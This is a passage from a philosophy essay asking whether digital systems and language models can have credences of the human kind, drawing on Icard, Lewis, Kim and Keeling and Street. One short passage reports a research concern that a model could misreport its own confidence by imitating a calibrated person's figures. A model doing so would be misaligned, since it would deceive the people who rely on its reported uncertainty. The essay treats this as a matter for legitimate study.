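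where netᵢ is the sum of the weights connecting it to the nodes that are currently on. If these add up to 1.1, for example, the node comes on with probability 0.75. After enough steps, the pattern of active nodes amounts to an imagined room. To ask about rooms with a window and a lamp, one holds those two nodes on and runs the network. With Icard's weights, 81% of such rooms contain a chair, compared with 24% of rooms with a stove and a sink. Neither number is stored anywhere in the network, but each describes what it tends to produce.

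On this account, B has a credence of exactly 0.8 in the left jar, because its simulation tends to produce the left jar in 80% of the runs that include a red ball. The estimate B reaches on a given occasion, such as 0.77 or 0.83, is a result of using the credence, not the credence itself. A has no such propensity. But Icard presents sampling as one important form of credence, not the only one. For example, a non-expert may trust the experts and so be confident that P and NP, two classes of problems in computer science, are different, without imagining any scenarios in which they are.

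A propensity counts as a credence only if it meets the conditions about evidence and action. One of Icard's examples is a device by Francis Galton in which pebbles fall through rows of pins and pile up in slots. The pebbles tend to land in the middle, but this tendency is not a degree of confidence. The same conditions apply to a language model's output probabilities. The sampling account allows any material, since anything from pebbles to silicon can have propensities, but it restricts the procedure more than the core conditions do.

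The case of a hiker who meets a snake shows why the core conditions are still needed. She may know that poisonous snakes are rare in the area, yet the first thing she imagines may still be a bite. Falk Lieder and colleagues have suggested that the mind samples extreme outcomes far more often than they occur so that it doesn't overlook them. They estimated that someone deciding whether to text while driving would need 700 million samples to have an even chance of imagining a disaster if the mind sampled outcomes only as often as they occur. Icard is inclined to say that the hiker's inflated propensity to imagine a bite is her credence, because it drives her fear and her behaviour. But if she samples bites more often because they are bad, and then weighs each imagined bite by how bad it is, as B's rule would require, she counts their badness twice. Her propensity seems better described as a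 mixture of credence and desire.

Propensities satisfy the laws of probability automatically, so on Icard's account people's incoherent judgments must come from how they use their models. People judge that more English words end in "-ing" than have "n" as their second-to-last letter, although every "-ing" word has "n" in that position. They may be sampling the two groups separately and finding "-ing" words easier to recall. Icard offers this only as a possible explanation. If it is right, incoherent answers do not show that a person lacks credences, and the same would have to hold for language models.

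### Credence as a thought about probability

Lennertz defends a broader version of Moon and Jackson's view that credences are beliefs. He holds that every credence is a thought about evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. On this view, when Amy has a credence of 0.5 that her package has arrived, she is thinking that this is 50% probable on the evidence. One advantage of the view is that it can explain complicated attitudes to probability. Amy may think that if her mailman is at least twice as likely to be back from holiday as the post office is to have lost the package, then the package is 50% likely to have arrived. This is easy to understand as a thought with complicated content, but hard to understand as a degree of confidence in some simpler proposition.

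A common objection concerns evidence that a person cannot read. Suppose Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the last digit of the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 is 1 or 3. A prime of that size must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. She knows how to multiply and subtract, so her evidence already settles the matter, and the evidential probability is either 0 or 1. But she has not done the calculation, and she is 50% confident. She cannot believe that the evidential probability is 0.5, because she knows that it is not. (In fact the number ends in 1. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6, and 82,589,933 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4.)

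Lennertz replies that Amy accepts that the probability is 50% without believing it. To accept something, in this sense, is to rely on it for some purpose. For example, a person may accept Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land, although she knows that they are not strictly true. Lennertz leaves open whether Amy's acceptance is a credence or only looks like one because it affects her bets and plans in the same way.

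Both options have drawbacks. If acceptance is a credence, it seems to be one because of how it guides inquiry and action, which brings the view close to Icard's conditions. If it is not, Amy has no credence about whether her package has arrived, and someone who hasn't finished a sum has none about the answer. The view would then exclude a lot of ordinary uncertainty.

On this account, credences can have different physical realisers if thoughts about probability can. But the account makes credences harder to have, because a creature needs some grasp of probability to think about it, and critics object that young children and animals may lack this grasp. A's stored 0.8 could be read as a thought that the evidence supports the left jar to degree 0.8, or as the strength of a state whose content is only that the ball came from the left jar. To decide between these readings, we would have to know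 what else A could do with the number.

### Ordinary talk of confidence

Philosophers often introduce credence as how confident a person is. Goodman, in *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities*, argues that ordinary English speakers use "confident" for something else. Suppose Petra, Quinn and Rita are about to race, and Carl thinks Petra will win. We can ask how likely Carl thinks it is that Quinn will win, but it sounds odd to ask how confident he is that Quinn will win, since he thinks she won't. A decision theorist would still assign him a credence that she will, say 0.2. Goodman concludes that people have degrees of confidence only in what they think is true. Thinking something is true can be just making a best guess, as when a tennis fan thinks Djokovic will win Wimbledon but gives him a 25% chance.

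In another example, Juan thinks it 90% likely that he weighs at least 75 kg and 90% likely that he weighs at most 77 kg. At least one of these must be true, so the probability that both are true is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. If being confident meant having a credence of at least 0.85, Juan would be confident of each claim but not confident that he weighs between 75 and 77 kg. This sounds like a contradiction to most of the speakers Goodman consulted.

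Goodman's evidence consists of judgments about how sentences sound, and he warns that people used to thinking in probabilities may not share them. He also does not deny that people have subjective probabilities, which on his account are necessary for the corresponding degrees of confidence and usually coincide with them. But his argument does mean that calling a machine "75% confident" of something could mean two different things. In the ordinary sense, the machine must also think that the thing is true, at least as its best guess. In the theorists' sense, a credence of 0.2 in Quinn's victory counts just as much as a higher one. The claim that artificial systems can have the same kind of credence as humans uses the theorists' sense, and evidence that a machine is confident in one sense is not automatically evidence that it is confident in the other.

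### How finely to describe the role

The three systems can be compared by changing the price of the bet or the contents of the jars.

| | Price 70 | Price 79 | Price 90 | Price 70, identical jars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | buys | buys | refuses | refuses |
| **B** | buys in 99% of runs | buys in 61% of runs | buys in 0.4% of runs | almost never buys |
| **C** | buys | buys | buys | buys |

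A coarse description of the credence role might require a state that rises and falls with the evidence roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, and that makes the system buy a bet when the price is well below the credence times the payout and refuse it when the price is well above. A and B both have such a state, and C does not. A finer description might also require the system to give the same answer whenever it faces the same evidence and the same offer. A meets this requirement and B does not, as the column for a price of 79 shows. B comes closer to meeting it as it takes more samples. With 10,000 samples, its standard deviation falls to 0.004 and it buys at 79 in over 99% of runs. A still finer description could specify the procedure itself, and then B would differ from A however many samples it took.

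None of these differences is in the material. A and B could be two programs on one chip, or A could be made of cogs and B of falling pebbles. A detailed description of the role can therefore separate systems made of the same material, and a coarse one can group systems made of different materials. Anyone who says that credence is or is not multiply realisable has to specify how much detail the role includes.

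How much detail we need depends on what we want to explain. The coarse description is enough to explain why a system pays 70 but not 90, but we need to know that the system samples to explain why its answers vary. People's answers vary too. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to make the same numerical estimate twice and found that the average of the two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess alone, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart. Icard takes this as evidence that people draw their guesses from an inner distribution. Averaging would also improve B's estimates, but not A's, because A gives the same number every time.

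This might suggest that B has the human kind of credence and A has a schmedence. But people do not always behave like B. Someone who sees a die with five red faces and one green face will guess that the next roll will be red. If she imagined three rolls and went with the majority, she would say green about 7% of the time. Icard concedes that people seem to override sampling in cases like this, or not to use it at all. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether neurons encode probabilities directly or draw samples. If a person works like B when she estimates a quantity and like A when she looks at the die, a description fine enough to separate A from B would also divide her own credences into two kinds. Block and Fodor found much the same problem with "damn" and "darn", and it is a good reason to prefer the coarse description. Psychologists could still discover that the two procedures differ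 enough in their other effects to deserve separate names. Humans would then have two kinds of credence, and a digital system could share only one of them.

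## The argument that a digital system could have credences of the human kind

The coarse description of a credence's role mentions evidence, prices and choices but no neurons, so something other than a brain might fit it. The simplest argument that a digital system could have credences combines functionalism with computationalism. Keeling and Street, whose paper the journal *Inquiry* published in 2025, do not set it out in steps, but it can take this form:

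1. What makes a state a credence is its functional role.
2. One can state this role without naming any material.
3. One can state it computationally, so that any system that carries out the right computation has a state with that role.
4. A digital machine can carry out that computation.
5. So a digital system could have a state of the same kind as a human credence.

Premise 1 is functionalism about credence, the view that a state is a credence because of the role it plays. If the role were only evidence of credence, a machine could have a state with that role but no credence.

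Functionalists disagree about how to specify the role. Some use everyday truisms, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. Psychofunctionalists use scientific psychology, which is likely to add detail about how human minds work. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies both versions to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to write down beliefs and plans in English and then act on them. On the everyday version, it follows almost directly that these programs can have beliefs and desires, because their designers made them to fit the truisms. A psychofunctionalist may deny this because the programs' internal workings are so different from those of people. A digital system with a more human psychology would avoid this objection.

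Premise 2 is not trivial, because some roles require a particular material or body part. Only someone who gives blood can be a blood donor. Block's toy theory of pain refers to pin pricks and wrinkled brows, so a machine with no brow could not satisfy it. A defender of premise 2 therefore has to describe the inputs to a credence as evidence and its outputs as choices, rather than as light on a retina and movements of a hand. She then has to explain what makes a string of text evidence for a machine, and what makes the machine's printed reply a choice.

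Premise 3 is computationalism about credence. For it to be true, carrying out the right computation must give a system a state that does what a credence does, and not merely describe what a credence does. An astronomer's computer can calculate the orbit of Mars without orbiting anything. Computationalism is more plausible for credences than for orbits, because much of what a credence does is turn information into choices. System A's stored 0.8, for example, makes it buy some bets and refuse others. Philosophers who think that running a program is never enough for a mental state will still reject the premise. Others might think that credence is more like digestion than calculation, and so accept premise 2 but not premise 3.

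Premise 4 relies on the fact that a general-purpose computer can carry out any procedure that someone can specify step by step, given enough time and memory. If brains use continuous quantities, a digital machine can only approximate them, but it can do so very closely. Eight binary digits give 256 levels from 0 to 1, so no credence would be off by more than about 0.002, and nobody's behaviour reveals whether she is 70% or 70.2% sure of rain. System A shows that a machine can perform a small part of the role. Nobody has written down the computation for the rest, which includes weighing evidence on any subject and combining the result with many desires at once. The role of a human credence cannot require perfect consistency among all of a system's credences, since people would fail that test. If the role did require it, the premise would fail, because no real machine could check for such consistency.

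### Confident students and confident models

Many scientists who evaluate language models write as if some digital systems already had credences of the human kind. Ye and colleagues, whom Keeling and Street quote, point out that two models can get the same test score with different levels of uncertainty. They compare this to an exam in which two students choose the same answer but one is surer of it.

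Suppose two students answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but one of them hesitated between Canberra and Sydney. They get the same mark, but their teacher would expect the hesitant student to give way more easily if a classmate disagreed, and to do worse if the question were asked again in different words. The comparison is useful for models only if their uncertainty explains the same sorts of things. Keeling and Street conclude that scientists take a model's credences to play the same kind of causal role in the model as human credences do in people. If the model had only a schmedence, what the teacher knows about unsure students might not apply to it.

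Other researchers make similar assumptions. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) measures a model's confidence partly by how persistently it keeps its answer, which is much like the teacher's first test. *What large language models know and what people think they know* defines a "calibration gap" as the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and "the models' actual confidence".

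This is only moderate evidence that the scientists accept the same-kind claim. Someone can compare a fading battery to a tired runner without thinking that batteries get tired, or subtract a gambler's estimate from the true odds of a roulette wheel without thinking that the wheel has opinions. The word "actual" suggests more than a comparison, but the scientists were not writing about kinds of mental state and may never have considered the question.

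### Whether scientists mean it literally

Keeling and Street's semantic claim is that scientists generally mean such statements literally, as true or false descriptions of a model's credences. The statements look like descriptions, and scientists support them with measurements, which would be odd if the statements could not be true or false. Keeling and Street then reject the two non-literal readings they consider most obvious.

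One possibility is that "the model is 75% confident" is shorthand for a statement about output probabilities. This reading fits confidence about which token comes next, such as that "mat" will follow "the cat sat on the". But scientists also discuss a model's confidence that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, which is a claim about a film. Talk of this confidence could still be shorthand for the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether the claim is true or false. Such a shorthand would need a rule for choosing the question and the tokens that count as agreement, and Keeling and Street argue separately that no simple rule works. Some scientists may still use the shorthand without a precise rule. Lampinen and colleagues, for instance, write that the probability of a model's top answers "can be interpreted as a kind of confidence measure", which could be just a proposal for using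 the number.

On the other reading, scientists only want useful probabilities from a model and do not care whether these match anything inside it. A model is calibrated if, for example, the claims it rates as 80% likely are true 80% of the time. Calibrated figures help readers decide how far to trust an answer, whatever produces them. Keeling and Street reply that the scientists who develop these methods typically say they want models to be honest, including about their own internal states. Lin and colleagues warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. Suppose a model copies the figures of a doctor who is right in 80% of the cases where she says "80%". Its figures are as useful as hers, but they reflect her confidence and not its own. The warning makes sense only if the model might have some confidence of its own to misreport. This is Keeling and Street's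 best argument, although it applies only to scientists who want that kind of honesty. A company that just wants warning labels on its chatbot's answers may have no view on whether the probabilities match anything inside the model.

Fictionalists offer another non-literal reading, on which people who attribute beliefs to a chatbot are engaging in make-believe. Mallory (2023) develops a view of this sort in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that such a pretence may help conversation to flow without committing anyone to the beliefs being real. People's use of evidence to decide what a chatbot believes doesn't rule out this reading, since readers also look up passages to settle what Sherlock Holmes believed. But an engineer who worries that a model misreports its internal state is worried about an actual machine, and she can't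 find out whether it does by consulting a fiction.

There are exceptions, as Keeling and Street allow. Jessica, in the blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, satirises a talk in which the audience objects to the word "beliefs". The speaker readily switches to "probability distribution" and eventually to "pseudo-probability vectors", which nobody who cared about the literal meaning would do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask only whether models act as if they had degrees of belief, and they test this by checking how well a model's responses and choices fit together. Keeling and Street object to a behaviourist reading because scientists do not offer consistent choices as evidence, but this objection does not apply to work like Smolin and Wilder's.

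Scientists who mean these attributions literally may still be wrong. Someone who hears the wind and says that the ghost in the attic is angry has made a false claim about a ghost. Keeling and Street accept that if models have no credences, all literal claims about those credences are false for the same reason. Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call people "inflationists" if they accept at least some attributions of mental states to language models and "deflationists" if they are more sceptical. Deflationists can accept the literal reading too. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words such as "believes" make these systems seem more human-like than they are, and the warning would be pointless if everybody took the words as shorthand. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends keeping "belief" and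 "desire" for carefully specified functional roles, which is compatible with premise 1.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever give more weight to everyday descriptions. As Millière and Buckner report, they hold that because people consistently and literally describe models as answering questions, we have some initial justification for thinking that models do so. Answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so we also have some initial justification for thinking that models have those. But people learned to recognise answers from other people, whose answers do come with beliefs, so the habit of calling a model's outputs answers cannot settle whether the model has beliefs too.

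### The schmedence hypothesis

The rival to the same-kind claim is that a model's "confidence" is a different kind of state, a schmedence. Imagine a chatbot with a state that rises when the documents in its prompt support a claim, and that makes its wording firmer. If its owner puts it in charge of a warehouse, the same state has no effect on how much stock it orders. A human manager who grows more confident that demand will rise speaks more firmly and orders more stock. Psychologists would attribute both effects to her confidence, but the chatbot's state has only the first. That is a good reason to classify its state differently, even if "confident" describes its tone quite well.

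The schmedence hypothesis predicts that the chatbot has an inner state that tracks the evidence. A scientist who found such a state would refute the claim that the chatbot has no relevant inner state, but not the schmedence hypothesis. To tell a schmedence from a credence, she would have to test parts of credence's role that a schmedence might lack, such as the effect on choices when the stakes change.

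Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the models people interact with as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs. The term "quasi-belief" leaves open whether the state is also a real belief, whereas a schmedence is by definition not a credence.

Someone could accept the argument for digital credences and still think that today's models have only schmedences. But to claim that no digital system could have credences of the human kind, she would have to reject a premise. She might reject premise 1 by saying that states with the same role but different materials are different kinds of state, or premise 3 by saying that no computation is enough for the role.

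### What multiple realisability adds

Multiple realisability removes the identity theorist's in-principle objection that no computer could have credences because credences are brain states. But it does not show that any computer has them.

If a language model has credences of the human kind, then credence is multiply realisable, but the reverse does not follow. Let M be the claim that credence could have a digital realiser, and E the claim that some existing model has a credence of the human kind. Since E entails M,

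P(E) = P(M) × P(E | M).

Someone who is 90% sure of M, and thinks E only 10% likely if M is true, should have a credence of 0.09 in E.

On E itself, Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is that it is at least plausible that language models have credences, but that current evidence is inconclusive. They find that nobody has yet shown that credences best explain some of the models' abilities, such as spatial reasoning. Curtis-Trudel and Lennon (2025), in *Evaluating representationalist folk mentalism about LLMs*, argue that researchers who read or alter a model's internal states have not found representations of the sort that belief and desire require. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that there is no strong evidence that AI systems genuinely have the intentionality (states that are about things) that people attribute to them. These are reasons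 to lower P(E | M), but not to change P(M) much. A good argument that only living cells can realise a credence would lower P(M), and P(E) with it.

### Other grounds for the same conclusion

Someone who doubts computationalism can still think that a digital system could have credences. A functionalist may hold that the role of credence, like that of a valve-lifter, includes concrete effects on the world, and that a chip connected to sensors and motors could have those effects. She can then replace premises 3 and 4 with the claim that a digital device could play the role directly.

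Interpretationism attributes mental states based on a system's behaviour rather than the inner roles of its states. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe it roughly as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. If the same test applies to credences, a digital system could have them as long as it could behave in the right way, whatever it is made of and whatever computation it performs. Lederman and Mahowald think there is some evidence that existing models pass the test. Models can make up names for new things, such as the parts of a picture they have drawn with keyboard characters. This is easier to explain by supposing that the model intends to refer to those parts than by describing its implementation in detail.

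Smolin and Wilder show how one might test this for degrees of belief. They gave models 16 prompts about each case, asking, for example, how likely a patient is to have kidney disease and whether to test her for it. They inferred a single number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others, which worked well for the most capable models. They leave open whether interpretationism is true.

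Interpretationism places few limits on what a believer is made of, but it can set strict conditions on how it behaves. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein allow that a model could meet the usual conditions for having internal representations and still lack beliefs because its behaviour is too disorganised.

Interpretationism also gives weaker support to the claim that humans and machines can have the same kind of credence. Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a giant table. If it behaved well enough, an interpretationist would have to credit it with beliefs, whereas a functionalist could refuse because its inner states do not interact in the right way. An interpretationist can say that a woman and a machine have the same credence because the same hypothesis explains what both do. But on this view, as on behaviourism,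 the two might have no inner state in common. Functionalism and computationalism are more contentious, but they support the stronger claim that the two share an inner state.

### Credences without experience

None of the premises mentions pain, colour or any other experience, so one can restrict computationalism to propositional attitudes, as Fodor's 1975 theory does. Keeling and Street cite that theory to show that the restriction is not ad hoc. Someone who accepts the restriction can say that the right computation is enough for a credence that the stove is hot, but not for the feeling of a burn.

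Another difference between credences and pains supports the restriction. A pain that did not feel like anything would hardly be a pain. But a woman who is 90% sure that her train leaves at eight is still 90% sure when she is asleep or thinking about something else, and her confidence need not feel like anything. It seems to be a credence because of what would change it and what it would lead her to do.

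A critic may reply that the sleeping woman is still capable of experience, and that only creatures with this capacity have beliefs. One commenter on Jessica's post objects to attributing beliefs to language models because the word implies a sort of consciousness that computers lack. The train example does not refute this objection, since it shows only that a person can have a credence without having an experience at the time. But the critic then has to explain what consciousness contributes to the role of a credence, or reject premise 1 and say that the role is not enough.

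One possible answer is that consciousness contributes desire. Credences guide choices only in combination with desires. If desiring something requires a capacity for pleasure or displeasure, a system without experiences has no desires, and none of its states can play the whole role of a credence. A defender of the argument can reply that the role requires only a ranking of outcomes that guides choice, as in decision theory, and that a machine can have such a ranking without feeling pleasure or displeasure. Anyone who thinks that such a ranking is not a desire still has a reason to doubt that a system without experiences could have credences.

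## Whether different physical bases split a mental kind

A critic can accept that a chip could have a state that plays the role of a credence, but deny that it would be the same kind of state as a human credence, because something physically different fills the role. David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim did the most to develop the ideas behind this objection, both in reply to Putnam.

### Identities that hold for one type of creature

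In a 1969 review of the book that contained "Psychological Predicates", Lewis answered the octopus argument by saying that an identity can hold relative to a type of creature. Bickle explains this with three claims that seem inconsistent: only one lottery number wins, the winning number is 03, and the winning number is 61. The claims are consistent if only one number wins each week, 03 won this week and 61 won last week. In the same way, one physical state could be pain in human nervous systems and another could be pain in those of molluscs.

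An identity theorist who follows Lewis can therefore allow digital credences. A credence of 0.8 in rain could be a pattern of neural firing in humans and a pattern of voltages in a certain type of machine. But the two patterns may still not belong to the same kind, just as 03 and 61 can both be winning lottery numbers and have little else in common.

It is also unclear how narrow the types should be. Human brains change with development, injury and the demands of new tasks, and Bickle quotes the philosopher Terence Horgan's suggestion that one person's mental states might have several neural bases even at a single moment. Suppose a woman thinks on Monday, and again on Friday, that there is an 80% chance of rain that day, but different neurons are responsible each time. If identities held only for one brain at one time, she would be in two different states, and a psychologist could not assume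 that what explained her behaviour on Monday would explain it on Friday. Most of us would say that she is equally confident on both days, since her confidence makes her take an umbrella each time. If she can be in the same state with different neurons, the critic needs a further reason to think that having chips instead of neurons would make it a different state.

### The role and what fills it

Functionalists disagree about whether a mental state is the role or whatever fills it. On the role version, to have a credence of 0.8 in rain is to have some state that plays a certain role, R. On the role-filler version, the credence is the particular state that plays R, just as the valve-lifter in some engines is a camshaft.

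Lewis held the role-filler version. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, did not rest the identity theory on its simplicity, as earlier identity theorists had. He thought that the identity follows from an argument, which he sets out in *Reduction of Mind* (1994). Applied to credence, it runs:

1. A credence of 0.8 in rain = the state that plays R.
2. Neural state N = the state that plays R.
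3. So a credence of 0.8 in rain = N.

Line 1 comes from analysing the concept and line 2 from science. Line 2 could have been false. Lewis allows that, as far as the concept goes, the state that plays a mental role might be a pattern of currents on a silicon chip or something in an enormous collection of beer cans. He thinks we already know enough to rule out chips and cans in our own case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* notes that he called his view an identity theory. Lewis wrote that he did not know whether he was a functionalist, because people dispute what the term means.

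Suppose that a woman and a machine are both 80% confident that it will rain. She is in state N, which plays R in humans, and the machine is in electronic state E, which plays R in machines of its type. On the role version, they are in the same state, because each has a state that plays R. On the role-filler version, her credence is N and the machine's is E, so the two credences are different states, even though "the state that plays R" describes both.

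The role-filler version does not make the machine's state a schmedence, because two different states can belong to one broader kind, as a robin and a sparrow are both birds. And the role version does not guarantee that the state the woman and the machine share is scientifically interesting. Bricks and rubber wedges can both hold a door open, but what we learn about bricks need not apply to wedges. On either version, we still have to ask whether the same explanations and generalisations apply to her confidence and the machine's.

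Lewis complicated the role-filler version in "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980). His Martian reacts to pain as we do, but his pain is the inflation of cavities in his feet. His madman is human and has the usual neural state, but it makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. In *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, Alward (2004) summarises Lewis as arguing that the identity theory cannot allow for the Martian's pain and functionalism cannot allow for the madman's. To allow for both, Lewis proposed that a creature is in pain if it is in the state that typically plays the role of pain in its population. He took a similar view of beliefs and desires in the *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983). An interpreter working out what Karl believes and desires should also consider others of Karl's kind, unless Karl is a unique being.

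Lewis's view has the odd consequence that whether a machine has a credence can depend on machines with which it has no contact. Suppose that a fault in one copy of System A, the program that calculates the odds on the jars, stops the 0.8 in its memory from affecting its bets. The faulty copy still has a credence of 0.8, because the same stored number guides the bets of the other copies. If no other copy had ever existed, it would have no such credence. Someone who finds this hard to accept can instead require a state to play the role of a credence in the system that has it. Neither this requirement nor Lewis's rules out credences in systems made of chips.

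### Kim's argument from jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, starts from jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose people examine millions of samples of jade and find them all green, then learn that every sample was jadeite. The samples strongly support "jadeite is green" but don't support "nephrite is green". Kim concludes that "jade is green" is two generalisations joined together, and that evidence for one does not carry over to the other.

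Philosophers call a generalisation projectible if finding that it holds in some cases gives us reason to expect it to hold in others. Kim shows why we can't treat every generalisation this way. Every black raven is an example of "everything that is either a raven or a swan is black". If black ravens confirmed that statement, they would also confirm that all swans are black, which follows from it. Some categories described with "or" do support generalisation. Every emerald is either African or non-African, but we can generalise from African emeralds to others because they are alike in the ways that affect their colour.

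Kim's argument about pain runs as follows:

1. Mental states occur only when certain physical conditions are present, and generalisations about them hold because of the physical mechanisms involved.
2. If pain is multiply realised, these mechanisms are of very different kinds in humans, reptiles and Martians.
3. So a generalisation about pain that holds in humans gives us no reason to expect it in Martians.
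4. A scientific kind has to support generalisations that carry over from some of its members to others.
5. So if pain is multiply realised, it is not a scientific kind.

His example is the generalisation that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. If this is true of humans, that is because of how human brains are wired. Martians have different wiring, so we should not expect them to become anxious just because we would.

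Kim replies to Fodor that if pain occurs exactly when one of its many physical realisers does, pain should be as mixed as those realisers. He thinks calling pain "the property of having some state that plays the role" does not help, because that is only another way of referring to the same realisers.

He also gives a more direct argument from causal powers. When a physical state N realises a woman's pain, her pain has exactly N's causal powers. Otherwise the pain would have effects that its physical basis could not explain, which a physicalist cannot accept. Scientists group things into kinds by their causal powers. So if the physical states that realise pain in two species have different causal powers, the pains belong to different kinds.

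Kim does not conclude that there are no pains or that psychology is a pseudoscience. He proposes "local reduction", in which scientists explain the psychology of each species, or of each narrower type of physical structure, by its own physical mechanisms. The bridge laws that connect mental and physical terms then take this form:

If x is a member of S, then x is in M if and only if x is in P.

S could be humans, M pain and P a neural state. For Martians, P would be something else. A general psychology would just be a collection of these separate theories, and Kim warns anyone pursuing it to be "careful, above all, with your inductions". For credence, this would leave a science of human confidence and perhaps one of machine confidence. "Credence" might still be a useful word for both, as "jade" and "table" are, but it would not refer to a single scientific kind.

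If Kim is right, the human and machine states differ in kind in the sense that matters to the same-kind claim. But step 3 does not follow if the mechanisms differ only in ways that do not affect the generalisation. Kim himself says that human psychology is possible only because people do not differ much physically in psychologically relevant ways. We would have to find out how far the relevant similarities extend beyond humans. The human evidence alone may not show that Martians become anxious, but if a biologist learned that anxiety helps any animal avoid unpredictable injury, that would be some reason to expect it in Martians.

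### Fodor's reply and the case of temperature

In "Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years" (1997), Fodor replied to Kim that pain is not like jade. A stone is jade because it is jadeite or nephrite, whereas a state is pain because of its role, and there is no fixed list of the physical states that could play that role. He also argued that only empirical research can show whether generalisations about pain carry over from one physical basis to another. The success of the special sciences suggests that very different physical processes often produce the same higher-level regularities, though Fodor admitted that he did not know why.

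The case of bricks and wedges shows that Fodor's appeal to the role is not enough by itself. His point that the question is empirical is stronger. Kim is right that we should be cautious about applying generalisations to creatures with a very different physical make-up, but some of those generalisations may still turn out to apply.

According to Bickle, philosophers such as Patricia Churchland and Clifford Hooker pointed out that temperature has different physical bases in different materials. In a gas, it is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, where the molecules can only vibrate in place, it is their mean maximal kinetic energy. In a plasma, which has no intact molecules, it is something else, and even a vacuum can have a temperature because of the radiation in it. These philosophers used the example to defend reductionism, since physicists count temperature as a successful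 reduction despite these differences. This supports Kim's claim that local reductions are common in science.

But temperature also counts against his claim that a multiply realised kind cannot be a scientific kind. Heat flows from a hotter body to a colder one whether the bodies are solids or gases, and someone who has tested a thermometer in water can use it in air. Physicists can explain why. Let S be a system's entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with its overall state, and E its energy. Then its temperature T satisfies

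1/T = dS/dE

with its volume and contents fixed. When energy moves from a system where T is high to one where T is low, the second gains more entropy than the first loses. So the transfer makes more arrangements available overall, and it is overwhelmingly likely to go in that direction. This explanation does not depend on whether the energy belongs to moving molecules or to radiation.

Kim could say that this makes the bases of temperature less different than they seemed. A defender of digital credences can say the same about neurons and chips if she finds a common explanation of how confidence works in both. That explanation is all she needs to claim that human and digital credences are the same kind. It is disputable whether they would still be a case of multiple realisation, and Lawrence Shapiro has turned this point into a dilemma.

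### Which generalisations about credence carry over

The test for credence, then, is whether we have reason to expect psychologists' findings about human confidence to hold in a digital system too. For each finding, the answer depends on why people behave that way.

Some findings carry over easily from human to digital credences because they are close to the definition of credence. If a state has to change with the evidence and guide bets to count as a credence, every digital credence will do both. Kim makes a similar point about mental states defined by a whole psychological theory: humans and Martians can share one only if the whole theory is true of both. But things can share the features by which people recognise them and still differ in kind, as the two minerals called jade do. Findings that go beyond the definition are therefore better evidence that human and machine credences belong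 together.

People usually become more confident of a claim when they get evidence for it, but often by less than Bayes' rule requires. In an example from the psychologist Ward Edwards, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. The probability that the bag is the mostly red one is 1 / (1 + (3/7)⁴), or about 0.97, but Edwards reported that people typically say between 0.7 and 0.8.

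We would have reason to expect a digital system to update in the right direction if its designers had programmed it to, as with System A. The same would be true if training had rewarded it for accurate predictions in many situations where the evidence varied, since a system that ignored the evidence would do badly. Neither reason involves neurons, and natural selection may have favoured updating in animals for a similar reason.

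We would need to know what makes people excessively cautious before expecting the same of a digital system. Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater have suggested that people imagine a small number of cases and then move their estimate towards the middle, because a small sample can mislead. For example, someone might start with a count of one for each bag and add five imagined cases. Her average answer would be (5 × 0.967 + 1) / 7, or about 0.83. If this is why people are cautious, a digital system that used the same procedure would be cautious too. If people instead dislike giving extreme numbers, we would need a reason to think that the system was similarly reluctant. System A would report 0.97 whichever explanation is right.

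**Betting in line with confidence.** If the prize is the same, people generally prefer betting on something they are sure of to betting on something they doubt. To expect this of a digital system, we would need to know that it ranks outcomes and that the state behind its reported confidence also affects its choices. Its designers might have built in that connection, or training might have produced it by rewarding choices that succeeded when the system's estimates were accurate. Training it only to give accurate percentages would not be enough, because it might learn to say "80%" when asked but use some other process to choose a bet, like the warehouse chatbot whose confidence affected its wording but not its orders.

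Human betting also depends on more than confidence. Chip Heath and Amos Tversky found that people who feel knowledgeable about a subject often prefer betting on their own judgment to betting on a lottery with the same chance of winning. If they have this preference because they expect credit for being right, we should expect it only in systems that want credit or something like it.

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions. In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described an experiment in which people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. The participants were right about 53% of the time, but their average confidence was about 68%. On easier questions, people tend to be less overconfident and are sometimes underconfident.

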